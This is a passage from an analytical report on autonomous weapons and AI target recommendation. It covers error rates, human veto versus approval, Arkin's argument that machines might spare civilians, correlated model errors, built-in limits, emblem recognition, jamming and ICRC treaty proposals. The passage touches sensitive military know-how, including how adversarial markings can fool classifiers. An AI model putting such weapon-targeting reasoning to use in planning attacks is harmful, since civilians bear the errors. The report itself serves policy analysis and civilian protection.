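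The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal for one such precaution, which would automatically check target lists against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would probably have flagged a school with its own website. The extra work also looks manageable. If the check had flagged 5% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, staff would have had about 17 a day to examine. But it would miss a school that no public source shows, and reviewers might come to assume that any site without a flag was military.

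Palantir's new feature carries a similar risk if it re-examines only the intelligence already on file. It could detect a contradiction between two records, but it would miss a lone record that is ten years out of date unless it also checked the record's age or obtained a new image.

Armies could measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting some. Airport security already does this. Software inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real luggage to see whether staff notice. An army could add known civilians and schools to a review queue, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone could attack. If reviewers caught all 60 planted mistakes, the upper limit on their miss rate would be 5% by the 3/n rule, provided the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as real ones.

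Such measurements need records of what the software proposed and what the reviewer did. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when reporters asked the Pentagon about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had killed civilians and reportedly involved AI, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. A military can't calculate how often reviewers correct its software if it doesn't know which strikes the software influenced.

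### A veto when there are only seconds

A supervised autonomous weapon, which an operator can only veto, attacks by default any target that nobody has time to examine.

Suppose a ship's radar shows ten objects that will arrive in 50 seconds, eight of them missiles and two harmless aircraft, and the operator needs 15 seconds to assess each one. The operator has time to assess three, leaving seven that include, on average, 5.6 missiles and 1.4 harmless aircraft. If the weapon needs approval for each shot, it holds fire on all seven, and the missiles among them get through. If the operator has only a veto, the weapon fires on all seven, including the harmless aircraft.

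The operator has the same amount of time to think whether the weapon needs approval for each shot or fires unless vetoed. If that time runs out, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, possibly letting an attack through, while one that fires unless vetoed shoots, possibly at the wrong target. A veto therefore suits a ship under heavy missile attack in empty airspace, but a gun at a border post should need approval for each shot.

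ARI warns that automation bias is strongest where speed matters most. The pathology experiment only partly supports this, because time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often. But those experts could see the tissue for themselves, while an operator who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" has no other evidence to check the label against.

A veto can work when the operator has a separate source of information, enough time to use it, and a weapon that can still abort after a late refusal. A drone that takes two minutes to reach a truck and sends back clear video might meet all three conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no separate source of information.

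## Whether automatic weapons could err less than soldiers

People often miss a machine's mistakes, but soldiers also make many mistakes without a machine's help. Some roboticists and lawyers therefore argue that autonomous weapons could one day save civilian lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gave a well-known version of this argument in 2013. It runs roughly as follows:

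1. Soldiers often mistake civilians for fighters.
2. Fear, anger, tiredness and the need to protect themselves cause many of these mistakes.
3. A machine feels none of this, and it can risk its own destruction while it waits to be sure.
4. A good enough machine would therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
5. Forbidding such a machine would cost lives.

Arkin adds that machines will have better sensors and will combine information from more sources before they fire. He thinks there may be a moral duty to use them if they come to outperform soldiers. Heller thinks there would be a legal duty too, because the laws of war require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

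Neither claims that today's weapons are good enough. Arkin expected machines to reach this standard "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. He later suggested limiting them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the Korean border zone.

### How often soldiers misidentify people

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA, 2018), a non-profit that studies military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, in Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post had come under attack every day for a week. They saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon slung across the back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls cutting grass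 with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17.

Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties (17%) during the major combat in Iraq in 2003. Trabucco and Heller note in *Beyond the Ban* that the share was 24% in the 1991 Gulf War.

These figures are shares of casualties, so they don't show how often soldiers misjudge what they see. Twenty deaths from friendly fire are 20% of the total if the army loses 100 people and 2% if it loses 1,000. Comparing soldiers with a machine requires the number of wrong shots per harmless person encountered, but armies rarely count the times when soldiers rightly held their fire.

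CNA's finding also implies a limit on what better identification could achieve, because most of the other half of the casualties were bystanders hit in attacks on real targets. A weapon that halved misidentification and changed nothing else would therefore reduce civilian casualties by about a quarter.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the diplomats in Geneva, argues that automation can protect bystanders too. One of its examples is a missile, then in development, designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. But a person can still choose the target of such a missile, so examples like this support automatic guidance more than automatic target selection.

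### Fear, fatigue and anger

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that stress causes mistakes. Heller cites a study in which anxious police officers shot at almost one in five surrendering suspects, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Even 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to fire at the wrong target.

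Trabucco and Heller write that people holding a gun are more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand. The soldiers in Kunar, who were armed and expecting an attack, may have been especially likely to mistake a sickle for a rifle. A camera's software would not have this bias, though it could still confuse the two shapes.

Anger also leads to deliberate harm. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

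A robot would not lash out after losing a friend, but Arkin's list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and looting, which are often deliberate policies. A commander with such aims could write them into a target profile, and the weapon would carry them out, whereas some soldiers might refuse. Arkin notes that militaries may be reluctant to build robots that can refuse orders.

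### Flight PS752

Other errors begin in the equipment, before anyone has to make a judgement. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An operator launched the missiles, so the weapon was not autonomous.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concludes that the operator had probably failed to align the unit's direction system. An error of 105 degrees would have made an airliner coming from the airport, to the southeast, seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, at a time when Iran expected an American counterstrike. No one had corrected the error in the six hours the unit had been operating. In its own earlier report, Iran put the error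 at 107 degrees and said it had "initiated a hazard chain", according to DW.

An automatic weapon would have been unaffected by stress, but it would have received the same false direction. It might have detected the fault if its designers had programmed it to compare its radar tracks with known departures, since four other airliners had taken off just before. Without that check, it would have misplaced all of them by the same angle and might have fired at the first.

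Canada's investigators say the misalignment alone should not have led to the shootdown. They blame wider failures, including Iran's decision to keep the airspace open while its air defences were on high alert beside an international airport. Iran says the operator fired without the approval he needed, and the investigators knew of nothing that contradicted this. If so, a less autonomous weapon, with a launcher that stayed locked until headquarters approved the shot, might have saved the airliner.

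### Whether a machine would wait

Arkin's best point is that a machine does not need to protect itself. The soldiers in Kunar fired because they thought they were about to be attacked. A robot on the same ridge could have moved closer and looked again. The United States similarly argues that robots reduce the need to fire in self-defence and let forces exercise "tactical patience".

But the American paper's examples include remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots that scout ahead of a patrol. With these, a person still decides whether to fire. The advantage therefore comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which an army can do without an autonomous weapon.

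Physical safety does not guarantee patience either. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which drones, whose crews were far from danger, had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and says the drones' reputation for precision had made forces complacent, leaving their procedures inadequate. The figure applies to one period of one war, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions.

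One such case took place in Uruzgan province in 2010. The crew of a Predator drone watched a convoy for about three and a half hours as the vehicles changed direction several times and stopped for the passengers to pray. Analysts studying the video reported children, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, and described the convoy in more threatening terms than the analysts had. Helicopters then attacked the convoy while it was about 12 km from those troops, causing 23 civilian casualties.

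Arkin would call this "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. He gives Iran Air Flight 655 as another example. A program could avoid that particular bias. But the drone's crew was trying to protect soldiers on the ground, and a machine with the same task would also endanger those soldiers if it waited too long.

Although a robot has no survival instinct, an army that has only a few expensive robots may protect them by setting their thresholds low, so that they fire on weaker evidence of a threat.

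### A fair human baseline

Soldiers' performance can improve as well. After 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation. It also placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell, without apparent harm to the mission or to the force's own troops.

Heller doubts that soldiers can be trained out of their biases, and he cites American and Canadian military studies that reached similar conclusions. The Afghan results are compatible with this, since the changes helped mainly by giving soldiers fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, whether or not they had become better at making them. An autonomous weapon should therefore have to outperform a well-prepared force, because an army that cares about civilians could use such a force instead.

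### Equal averages, different mistakes

Suppose that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average. It may still make far more of them in certain places, as in this invented example:

| Harmless people encountered | Soldiers fire wrongly | Weapon fires wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes (90% of encounters) | 5% | 2% |
| Harvest, when many people carry tools (10%) | 5% | 22% |
| All encounters | 5% | 4% |

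The weapon is better overall, but it puts farmers at harvest in more than four times as much danger as soldiers do. Using the weapon in ordinary scenes and soldiers at harvest would be better than using either alone, with an error rate of 2.3%. If the army moved to a district where harvest scenes made up 30% of encounters, the weapon's own error rate would double to 8%. This is a good argument for narrow missions, provided the army knows in advance which scenes the weapon handles badly.

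Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 guard posts each see one farmer carrying an unfamiliar tool. If the soldiers at each post have a 2% chance of mistaking it for a rifle, independently of the other posts, they will shoot about 20 farmers and almost certainly fewer than 40. If every post instead has a copy of the same weapon, and its model has a 2% chance of misclassifying the tool as a rifle, the average is still 20, but the weapons will shoot either all 1,000 farmers or none.

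Real cases fall somewhere in between. If n posts each have a chance p of a mistake, and r is the correlation between the mistakes at any two posts, then the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

In the example, this is about 4 farmers if r is 0, 44 if r is 0.1, and 140 if r is 1. Even a weak tendency to err together makes the result much less predictable.

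Soldiers share mistakes too, as the Patriot crews did when they were trained to trust the system. But soldiers also differ from one another, so one can catch another's error. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots ceased fire when they saw people in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear. Identical weapons could not catch one another's errors in this way, though one software update could correct every copy once somebody had noticed the mistake.

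### Fewer errors per shot, more deaths

Arkin's conclusion is about how many civilians die, while an error rate describes a single attack. The two are related like this:

civilians killed by mistake = attacks × share of attacks that are mistaken × deaths per mistaken attack

If autonomous weapons make attacks cheap and safe for the attacker, an army may carry out more of them. In this invented example, each mistaken attack kills one civilian:

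| | Attacks a year | Mistaken | Civilians killed | Correct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Autonomous weapons | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 3,800 |

Automatic weapons could err half as often as soldiers and still kill twice as many civilians if they carried out four times as many attacks. Halving the error rate reduces civilian deaths only if the number of attacks less than doubles. The extra attacks may also be more error-prone than average, because an army usually attacks the clearest targets first.

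A defender could answer that 3,800 correct attacks might end the war sooner. That is possible, but it is a different argument from claiming that fewer civilians would die because the weapon makes fewer mistakes. Lawfare reports that robotics companies have warned of armed conflict "at a scale greater than ever".

Heller accepts a similar objection, that autonomous weapons could lead to more wars. Voters in democracies turn against wars when their own soldiers or foreign civilians die, so weapons that spare both could make wars easier to start. He considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, though he says it also applies to most weapons of the past century. Burgoon (2018), in *Weapons of Automated Destruction and the Moral Duty to Protect Warfighters*, argues against this objection that stealth aircraft also protected their crews and did not cause a sudden increase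 in wars, but he offers no data, and the size of the effect is still unknown.

### The missing comparison

In 2022 Trabucco and Heller wrote that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers was "completely absent". There still appears to be no public trial that has tested a fielded weapon and soldiers on the same scenes. Human analysts did better than the software in Project Maven's published figures, but that software is a decision support system that labels images, not an autonomous weapon.

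Trabucco and Heller propose breaking each legal duty into smaller tasks. To spare the girls in Kunar, for example, a soldier or a weapon would have to recognise civilian clothes, tell cutting grass from digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Researchers would then measure how well people and machines do each task now, estimate how much both could improve, and identify the situations in which one is likely to outperform the other.

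Such a trial would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly fired at 4% of harmless people and the weapon at 2%, researchers would need to test each on about 1,100 independent scenes with harmless people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also have to include scenes with fighters, because a weapon that never fired would make no errors with civilians.

Fear would be hard to reproduce in a test. Soldiers who know nobody can hurt them will probably make fewer mistakes than they would in battle, which would make the weapon look worse. But if the test scenes resemble its training data, the weapon will also do better than it would in the field. The US military could avoid some of these problems by following CNA's advice to compare the rates of mistaken attacks in actual operations, though it would need reliable investigations of who died.

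### Killing without understanding

Some critics would oppose these weapons on moral grounds even if such a trial showed that they killed fewer civilians. Heller quotes the scholars Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who object that the machinery has "no conception of what it means to take a human life" and reduces its victim to a data point. The objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still considers such targeting unethical because he thinks people owe their enemies respect as human beings, even in war.

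Burgoon replies that society already lets algorithms help decide which patients receive an organ. The comparison is weak because a transplant program allocates scarce organs, while a weapon kills someone who might otherwise have lived.

Heller replies more convincingly that if it is wrong to kill people without recognising them as individuals, much of modern warfare is wrong too. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below, and an artillery crew may fire at a position that a radar has located. The victim of a missile cannot tell whether a person or a program selected the target. Trabucco and Heller add that a ban would "prefer more death to less death" if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

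This reply works well against anyone who accepts bombers and artillery but rejects a weapon that attacks tanks. It is less complete for a sentry gun that fires at individual people. Before artillery fires, someone has usually judged that a particular position is worth attacking at that moment, whereas nobody has made a judgement about the particular man who walks up to the gun.

Heller concedes that no evidence can refute the absolute form of the objection, because it rests on a moral premise that people either accept or reject. But not all critics hold it absolutely, and he quotes three philosophers who think it might be outweighed if autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. Anyone who agrees with them has to decide how many lives saved would be enough, and would then need a comparison of these weapons with soldiers, which is still missing.

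## Limits that can be built into the weapon and its mission

An army can make a weapon safer without first determining whether it makes fewer errors than a soldier. Commanders can restrict where, when and at what it fires, and engineers can add checks that block some of its shots. Each of these limits depends on an input, such as a clock, a map or a second sensor, and still allows some errors.

### Area and time

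For a weapon that patrols an area, the average number of wrong shots is:

harmless objects appearing per km² per hour × area × hours × false positive rate

Halving the area halves the wrong shots. But if real targets are spread evenly, it also halves the number of targets found, and precision stays the same. An area limit improves precision only when it raises the base rate. In this invented example, a weapon with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% searches for rocket launchers, and a radar has traced most of the rocket fire to one small part of a district:

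| | Whole district (100 km²) | Small area (5 km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 4 | 3 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 196 | 7 |
| Launchers attacked, on average | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked, on average | 9.8 | 0.35 |
| Share of attacks that are right | 27% | 89% |

This improvement lasts only while the launchers stay in the area. A launcher driving at 30 km/h from the centre of a 5 km² circle leaves it in two and a half minutes. Once all three have left, every vehicle the weapon attacks will be civilian. An area limit based on recent intelligence therefore also needs a time limit.

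The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Scharre points out in a commentary for CNAS (2023) that the previous version limited only time, and he concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive does require both limits, but it sets no maximum for either, so the area could be as small as a street or as large as a sea.

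An area limit also depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift that estimate by 2 km, the weapon could attack a village outside its permitted area without its software registering a violation. Designers can reduce this risk by making the weapon hold fire when its positioning sources disagree. They also have to stop the software from changing its own limits, for instance through learning during the mission. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group, includes this safeguard.

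### Places, targets and numbers of shots

Most autonomous weapons in service already operate under limits like these. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warns that armies are now loosening these limits.

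A barrier reduces wrong shots by keeping harmless people out of the weapon's view. The border gun in the earlier example scanned 7,200 harmless passers-by a month and fired on about seven of them. A fence that kept out 99% of the passers-by would reduce that to about one wrong shot every 14 months. It would not protect the 72 people a month who still got past, some of whom might be children or migrants who could not read the signs.

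CNA suggests starting with easier settings and moving to harder ones only after learning from the first. It names underwater warfare and air defence as settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Air defence is a doubtful example, because air defences shot down two civilian airliners, Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight PS752. It is an easy setting only if the airspace is closed to civilian traffic or the weapon has reliable data about that traffic.

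Limiting the type of target protects civilians best when the sensor responds to something they don't have, such as an air-defence radar, and less well when it responds to things they also use, such as trucks or buildings.

A cap on the number of shots limits the damage from an error, though it does not affect precision. A loitering munition with one warhead can make one mistaken attack, while a gun with a full magazine can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. Caps are most useful for weapons that share a model, because they tend to make the same errors together. In the earlier example, 1,000 guard posts might all mistake the same farm tool for a rifle. If only ten posts could fire before a person checked the results, the worst case would fall from 1,000 dead farmers to ten.

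A weapon that finds nothing to attack can return, switch itself off or blow itself up, and a timer can trigger any of these without a signal from an operator. But the mechanism can fail. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 munitions that reach their time limit would leave ten live warheads on the ground. Self-destruction can also injure people nearby.

### Holding fire on unfamiliar objects

A firing threshold alone doesn't protect unfamiliar objects, because a network can give them high scores, as the US Air Force's missile detector did.

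Engineers can add a second check that measures how far an input is from anything in the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it computes a score, and software can compare that list with the lists for the training images. The weapon then fires only if the score is high enough and the distance is small enough.

Suppose 100 unfamiliar objects set off confident alarms, 75 of them false. A check that rejected 90% of unfamiliar objects would leave ten alarms, seven or eight of them false. If it also rejected 10% of familiar targets by mistake, a sensitivity of 90% for those targets would fall to 81%.

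The check does not catch errors that involve ordinary-looking objects, such as a plain white van, which resembles thousands of vans in the training data no matter who is inside. The enemy can also lawfully use the check to protect its tanks by making them look strange. An army that loses many shots this way will be tempted to relax the distance limit. The American directive leaves room for such trade-offs, since it calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. Researchers have tested ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, but there appears to be no public evidence that any weapon in service has such a check.

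### Requiring sensors to agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to fire only when two different sensors agree. As with the repeated checks in the invented town, the benefit depends on how correlated their errors are. If each sensor has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is 0.01% when their errors are independent, but 0.2% when one in five of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second. Requiring agreement also means missing more real targets. If each sensor detects 90% of targets independently, both will detect only 81%.

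A designer can recover the lost targets by adding a third sensor and requiring any two of the three to agree. If p is the chance that a single sensor raises an alarm, the chance that at least two of the three do is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1% for harmless objects, this gives about 0.03%. With p at 90% for real targets, it gives 97%, which is better than one sensor alone. In the invented town with 100 fighters and 99,900 civilians, the results would be:

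| Rule for firing | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both of two, errors unrelated | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both of two, one false alarm in five shared | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Any two of three, errors unrelated | 97 | 30 | 77% |

If every pair of the three sensors shared one false alarm in five, the last rule's false positive rate would be between 0.2% and 0.6%. A third sensor that gives false alarms for the same reasons as the others therefore adds sensitivity but little or no safety.

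Rules that require more than one feature of a target to match have been in service for years. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches a radius of about 150 metres with infrared and radar sensors and attacks without confirmation from a person. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and two of the three must match. This rule protects against a faulty reading, such as when a sun-warmed rock looks like an engine. It offers less protection to a hot steel tractor, because the material and temperature readings would both be correct.

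### The ethical governor

Arkin, the roboticist who hopes that machines could spare civilians, also designed software to hold them back. He calls it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and each proposal has to pass a series of tests:

1. The robot's sensors must have identified the target with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission.
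2. No prohibition may apply, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
3. At least one mission rule must require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds fire.
4. The software searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least damage to bystanders. If even that is too much for the value of the target, it blocks the attack.

The rules that encode the laws of war are stored in a separate memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. When the governor blocks an attack, it shows the operator which rule caused the block.

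Arkin's team built a prototype by 2009 and tested it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control program proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the target was close to a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although it might have killed the people in the taxi.

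Both tests started from a correct identification, and Arkin's team stated that accurate target recognition was a major assumption of the work. If the sensors had labelled a group of farmers in a field as enemy soldiers with 95% certainty, no prohibition would have applied to soldiers in a field, a mission rule might have required the attack, and the governor would have allowed it. The governor blocked the first attack because a map showed a cemetery. It did not recognise a funeral, so that rule would not have protected the same mourners on an unmapped hillside.

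The governor can therefore prevent some attacks on correctly identified targets when the target is in the wrong place or the bomb is too large. It does little to prevent the false positives from classifiers discussed in earlier sections. It has apparently never gone beyond prototypes.

### Weapons that recognise protected people

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider Arkin's governor too ambitious, because reasoning about everything the law permits is difficult and could introduce fatal mistakes. They propose a simpler design in which people choose the target, as they do now, and the weapon aborts if its camera detects a red cross, a gesture of surrender or a protected site that nobody expected there. The weapon need not be autonomous, so a guided bomb could have this feature.

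A major advantage of this design is that the added software can only cancel attacks, so a mistake usually results in a missed target, which an army can attack again. The main exception is a missile that aborts in flight, because it needs a safe place to crash.

The added software can also miss the sign. If it recognises a visible red cross 90% of the time, but the cross faces the camera in only half of all approaches, it will stop 45% of the attacks on marked vehicles. Hinck and colleagues describe two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in the small crosses painted on the medics' vehicle. An infrared or radar sensor might not detect the paint. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that would also show up at other wavelengths and could send out a signal. Devitt et al. propose a related network that would amplify signals from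 protected people to those who decide on attacks. Neither proposal appears to be in use on a battlefield.

The newest version of the argument concerns software that recommends targets. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, from April 2026, notes that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers or protected emblems. Aid groups' activity can look military because they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. The article calls for pass/fail tests that software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that someone had validated it for the aid groups in that area.

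The tests would be cheap compared with most of the other proposals, though 300 passes in a row would still only show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. They would also miss many of the people at risk, because most aid groups use their own logos instead of the red cross and most civilians carry no sign. The school in Minab had no sign either. Galliott and Scholz suggest loading the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons, but if that list had come from the database that recorded the school as a military site, it would not have protected the school. Even a correct location is no help if the people or software directing an attack don't act on it. Hinck and colleagues cite the 2015 American air strike that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a case where the hospital's coordinates had been shared.

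### If the enemy paints red crosses on its tanks

Enemies might use the signs to protect themselves. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a crime under the laws of war, and a risky one, because a red cross is easy to spot from above and an army could ask the Red Cross whether it really has a clinic there. Their weapon reacts only to a sign that planners did not expect, so planners who have established that a cross is fake could still order the attack. Just Security adds that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians.

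The earlier rule for firing supports them. If the threshold is 90% and the weapon's only evidence is the red cross, it should ignore the cross only if fake ambulances outnumber real ones by at least nine to one. If ten of 60 marked vehicles were fake, a shot at any marked vehicle would be wrong five times in six.

This answers whether to fire at a marked vehicle, but an army may still decide not to buy the software. If painting an emblem on a vehicle can stop an expensive missile, commanders under pressure may switch the check off. Hinck and colleagues propose that a new emblem carry an encrypted signal to prove it is genuine. That would make copying harder, but somebody would have to distribute the codes to every clinic without any army obtaining them.

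Subtler tricks can also fool software. In one experiment, researchers altered a stop sign with marks that looked like wear, and a network classified it as a speed limit sign every time. Someone might similarly disguise a real red cross so that people could see it but software could not. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that found that a complete detection system still recognised the stop signs every time. They recommend publishing the software and images so that anyone can look for such weaknesses. Although this would also help attackers, it would be worse if only the enemy knew about a weakness.

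### Warning before shooting

Short of firing, a weapon that guards a place can track someone with a camera, alert a guard, sound a warning and finally request a person's permission to shoot. The firing rule applies to each of these steps separately. If a needless warning does a hundredth of the harm that a useful one averts, the weapon should warn anyone with at least a 1% chance of being an attacker, while firing may require a chance of 90% or more.

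Suppose the border gun without a fence sounded a warning before it fired on those seven harmless people a month. If 80% of them turned back and a guard recognised 90% of the rest as harmless, the gun would wrongly fire about once every seven months. The guard would have to examine only one or two people a month, although so few cases could make him inattentive.

Parts of this sequence are in service. South Korea's sentry robot can reportedly respond with either lethal or non-lethal force. For mobile weapons, the sequence is mostly a proposal. Arkin's team suggested that a robot unsure of its target could manoeuvre to get a better view. A slow drone over a road could do this, but a shell seconds from landing could not. A warning also reveals the gun's position and gives a real attacker time to act.

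### When jamming cuts the link

The last step in the sequence, asking a person, needs a working connection. A fixed gun can use a buried cable, but a drone depends on radio, and jamming affects the limits in different ways:

| Limit | What happens without a link |
|---|---|
| Area, time and number of shots | They still apply, but jamming satellite signals can upset the area limit |
| Recall by an operator | It fails, and only a timer or an automatic return remains |
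| Checks for unfamiliar objects and sensor agreement | They still work, but nobody can look at the doubtful cases |
| Ethical governor and lists of protected places | They still work, but only with the data loaded before launch |
| Recognition of painted emblems | It still works, while jamming might block an emblem that relies on a radio signal |
| Approval for each shot | The weapon must hold fire or attack by itself |

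A 2012 US Department of Defense rule dealt directly with the last case. It required armed drones and other unmanned vehicles whose weapons were meant to attack only targets selected by an operator to be designed not to select new targets when communications failed. The 2023 directive has no separate clause for this, but it lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, and it still defines such weapons as ones that attack only what an operator has selected. A fully autonomous weapon may continue without a link unless it can't finish within its limits. It must then break off, because it has no way to ask an operator.

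Drones that hold fire when jamming cuts them off are safer for civilians, but an army needs more of them. If jamming cuts off 60% of its drones, the army needs two and a half times as many to make the same number of attacks. This gives armies a strong reason to let drones choose targets by themselves. The Russian Molniyas found in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could jam them or call them back.

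For some targets, an operator can select a particular truck while the link works, and the drone then follows and hits that truck even if jamming cuts the link. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a target chosen in advance. Because a person has identified the target, the main remaining errors are that the drone switches to another truck on the way, or that it hits the right one after the link is lost and children have climbed in. This method doesn't help when the link fails before anyone has seen a target.

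### Recording and suspension

No limit will stop every wrong shot, but a record of each one can help investigators find the cause and prevent others. The record would need to include the sensor data, the score, the threshold, the weapon's position and any commands from an operator. Galliott and Scholz include a log of this kind in their proposal. A munition destroys its log when it explodes, unless it transmits the data first. Jamming can prevent that, but a second drone could film the strike.

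Before the military fields a weapon, the American directive requires officials to verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once the weapon is in service, the military must collect data and watch for changes that call for new tests. Under another of the directive's principles, people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, but none of these provisions requires them to do so after a civilian dies. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that the US has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The commentary is about Maven, which only recommends targets, but the same gap would matter more for a weapon that fires by itself.

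A suspension rule must specify how many errors trigger it. Permanently withdrawing a weapon after its first error would remove almost any weapon, because even one that is wrong only 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 attacks. Suppose an army accepts a 1% error rate and suspends the weapon once it has made six errors in 200 attacks. A weapon with a 1% error rate would have about a 2% chance of being suspended, while one with a 5% error rate would have a 94% chance. If the army also paused briefly after every known error to check whether other weapons have the same fault, it would find many problems before the sixth error.

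Either rule works only if the army hears about the errors. If it learned of one error in four, the weapon that was wrong 5% of the time would be suspended in about 4% of such periods. Just Security has called on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed.

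## Rules that states, the Red Cross and companies have proposed or adopted

A commander who limits a weapon to a small area and a short time can lift those limits for the next mission. Treaties, military policies and contracts can take some of that choice away. The main proposals restrict what a weapon may look for, require people to test or supervise it, or determine who is responsible for its mistakes, but none sets a maximum error rate.

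### Two bans and a list of restrictions

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises this approach, and the ICRC's longer position paper gives the details. For a weapon that fires on a classification, the proposed rules would work like this:

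| Proposed rule | What it would require | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Users can understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions | Mistakes that appear only outside the test conditions |
| Ban on targeting people | No target profile represents a person | Farmers, medics or surrendering soldiers classified as fighters |
| Only objects that are military by nature | The profile describes tanks or radars, not trucks or schools in military use | Objects that have returned to civilian use |
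| Limits on place, time and scale | No civilians are present, and the area, duration and number of strikes are limited | False alarms where real targets are rare |
| Supervision | An operator can step in and switch the weapon off | Mistakes that someone notices in time |

In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed treaty language for two of these rules. It would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That would outlaw an automatic sentry gun even if its classifier never made a mistake.

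The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk of unlawful killing. This argument is strongest in towns, where most people in view are civilians. It is weaker for trenches that civilians left long ago, because most people there are enemy soldiers, though some may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons.

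The ICRC explains the restriction to objects that are military by nature with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. The restriction would also cover the Russian drone that was looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, whereas a ban on targeting people would not.

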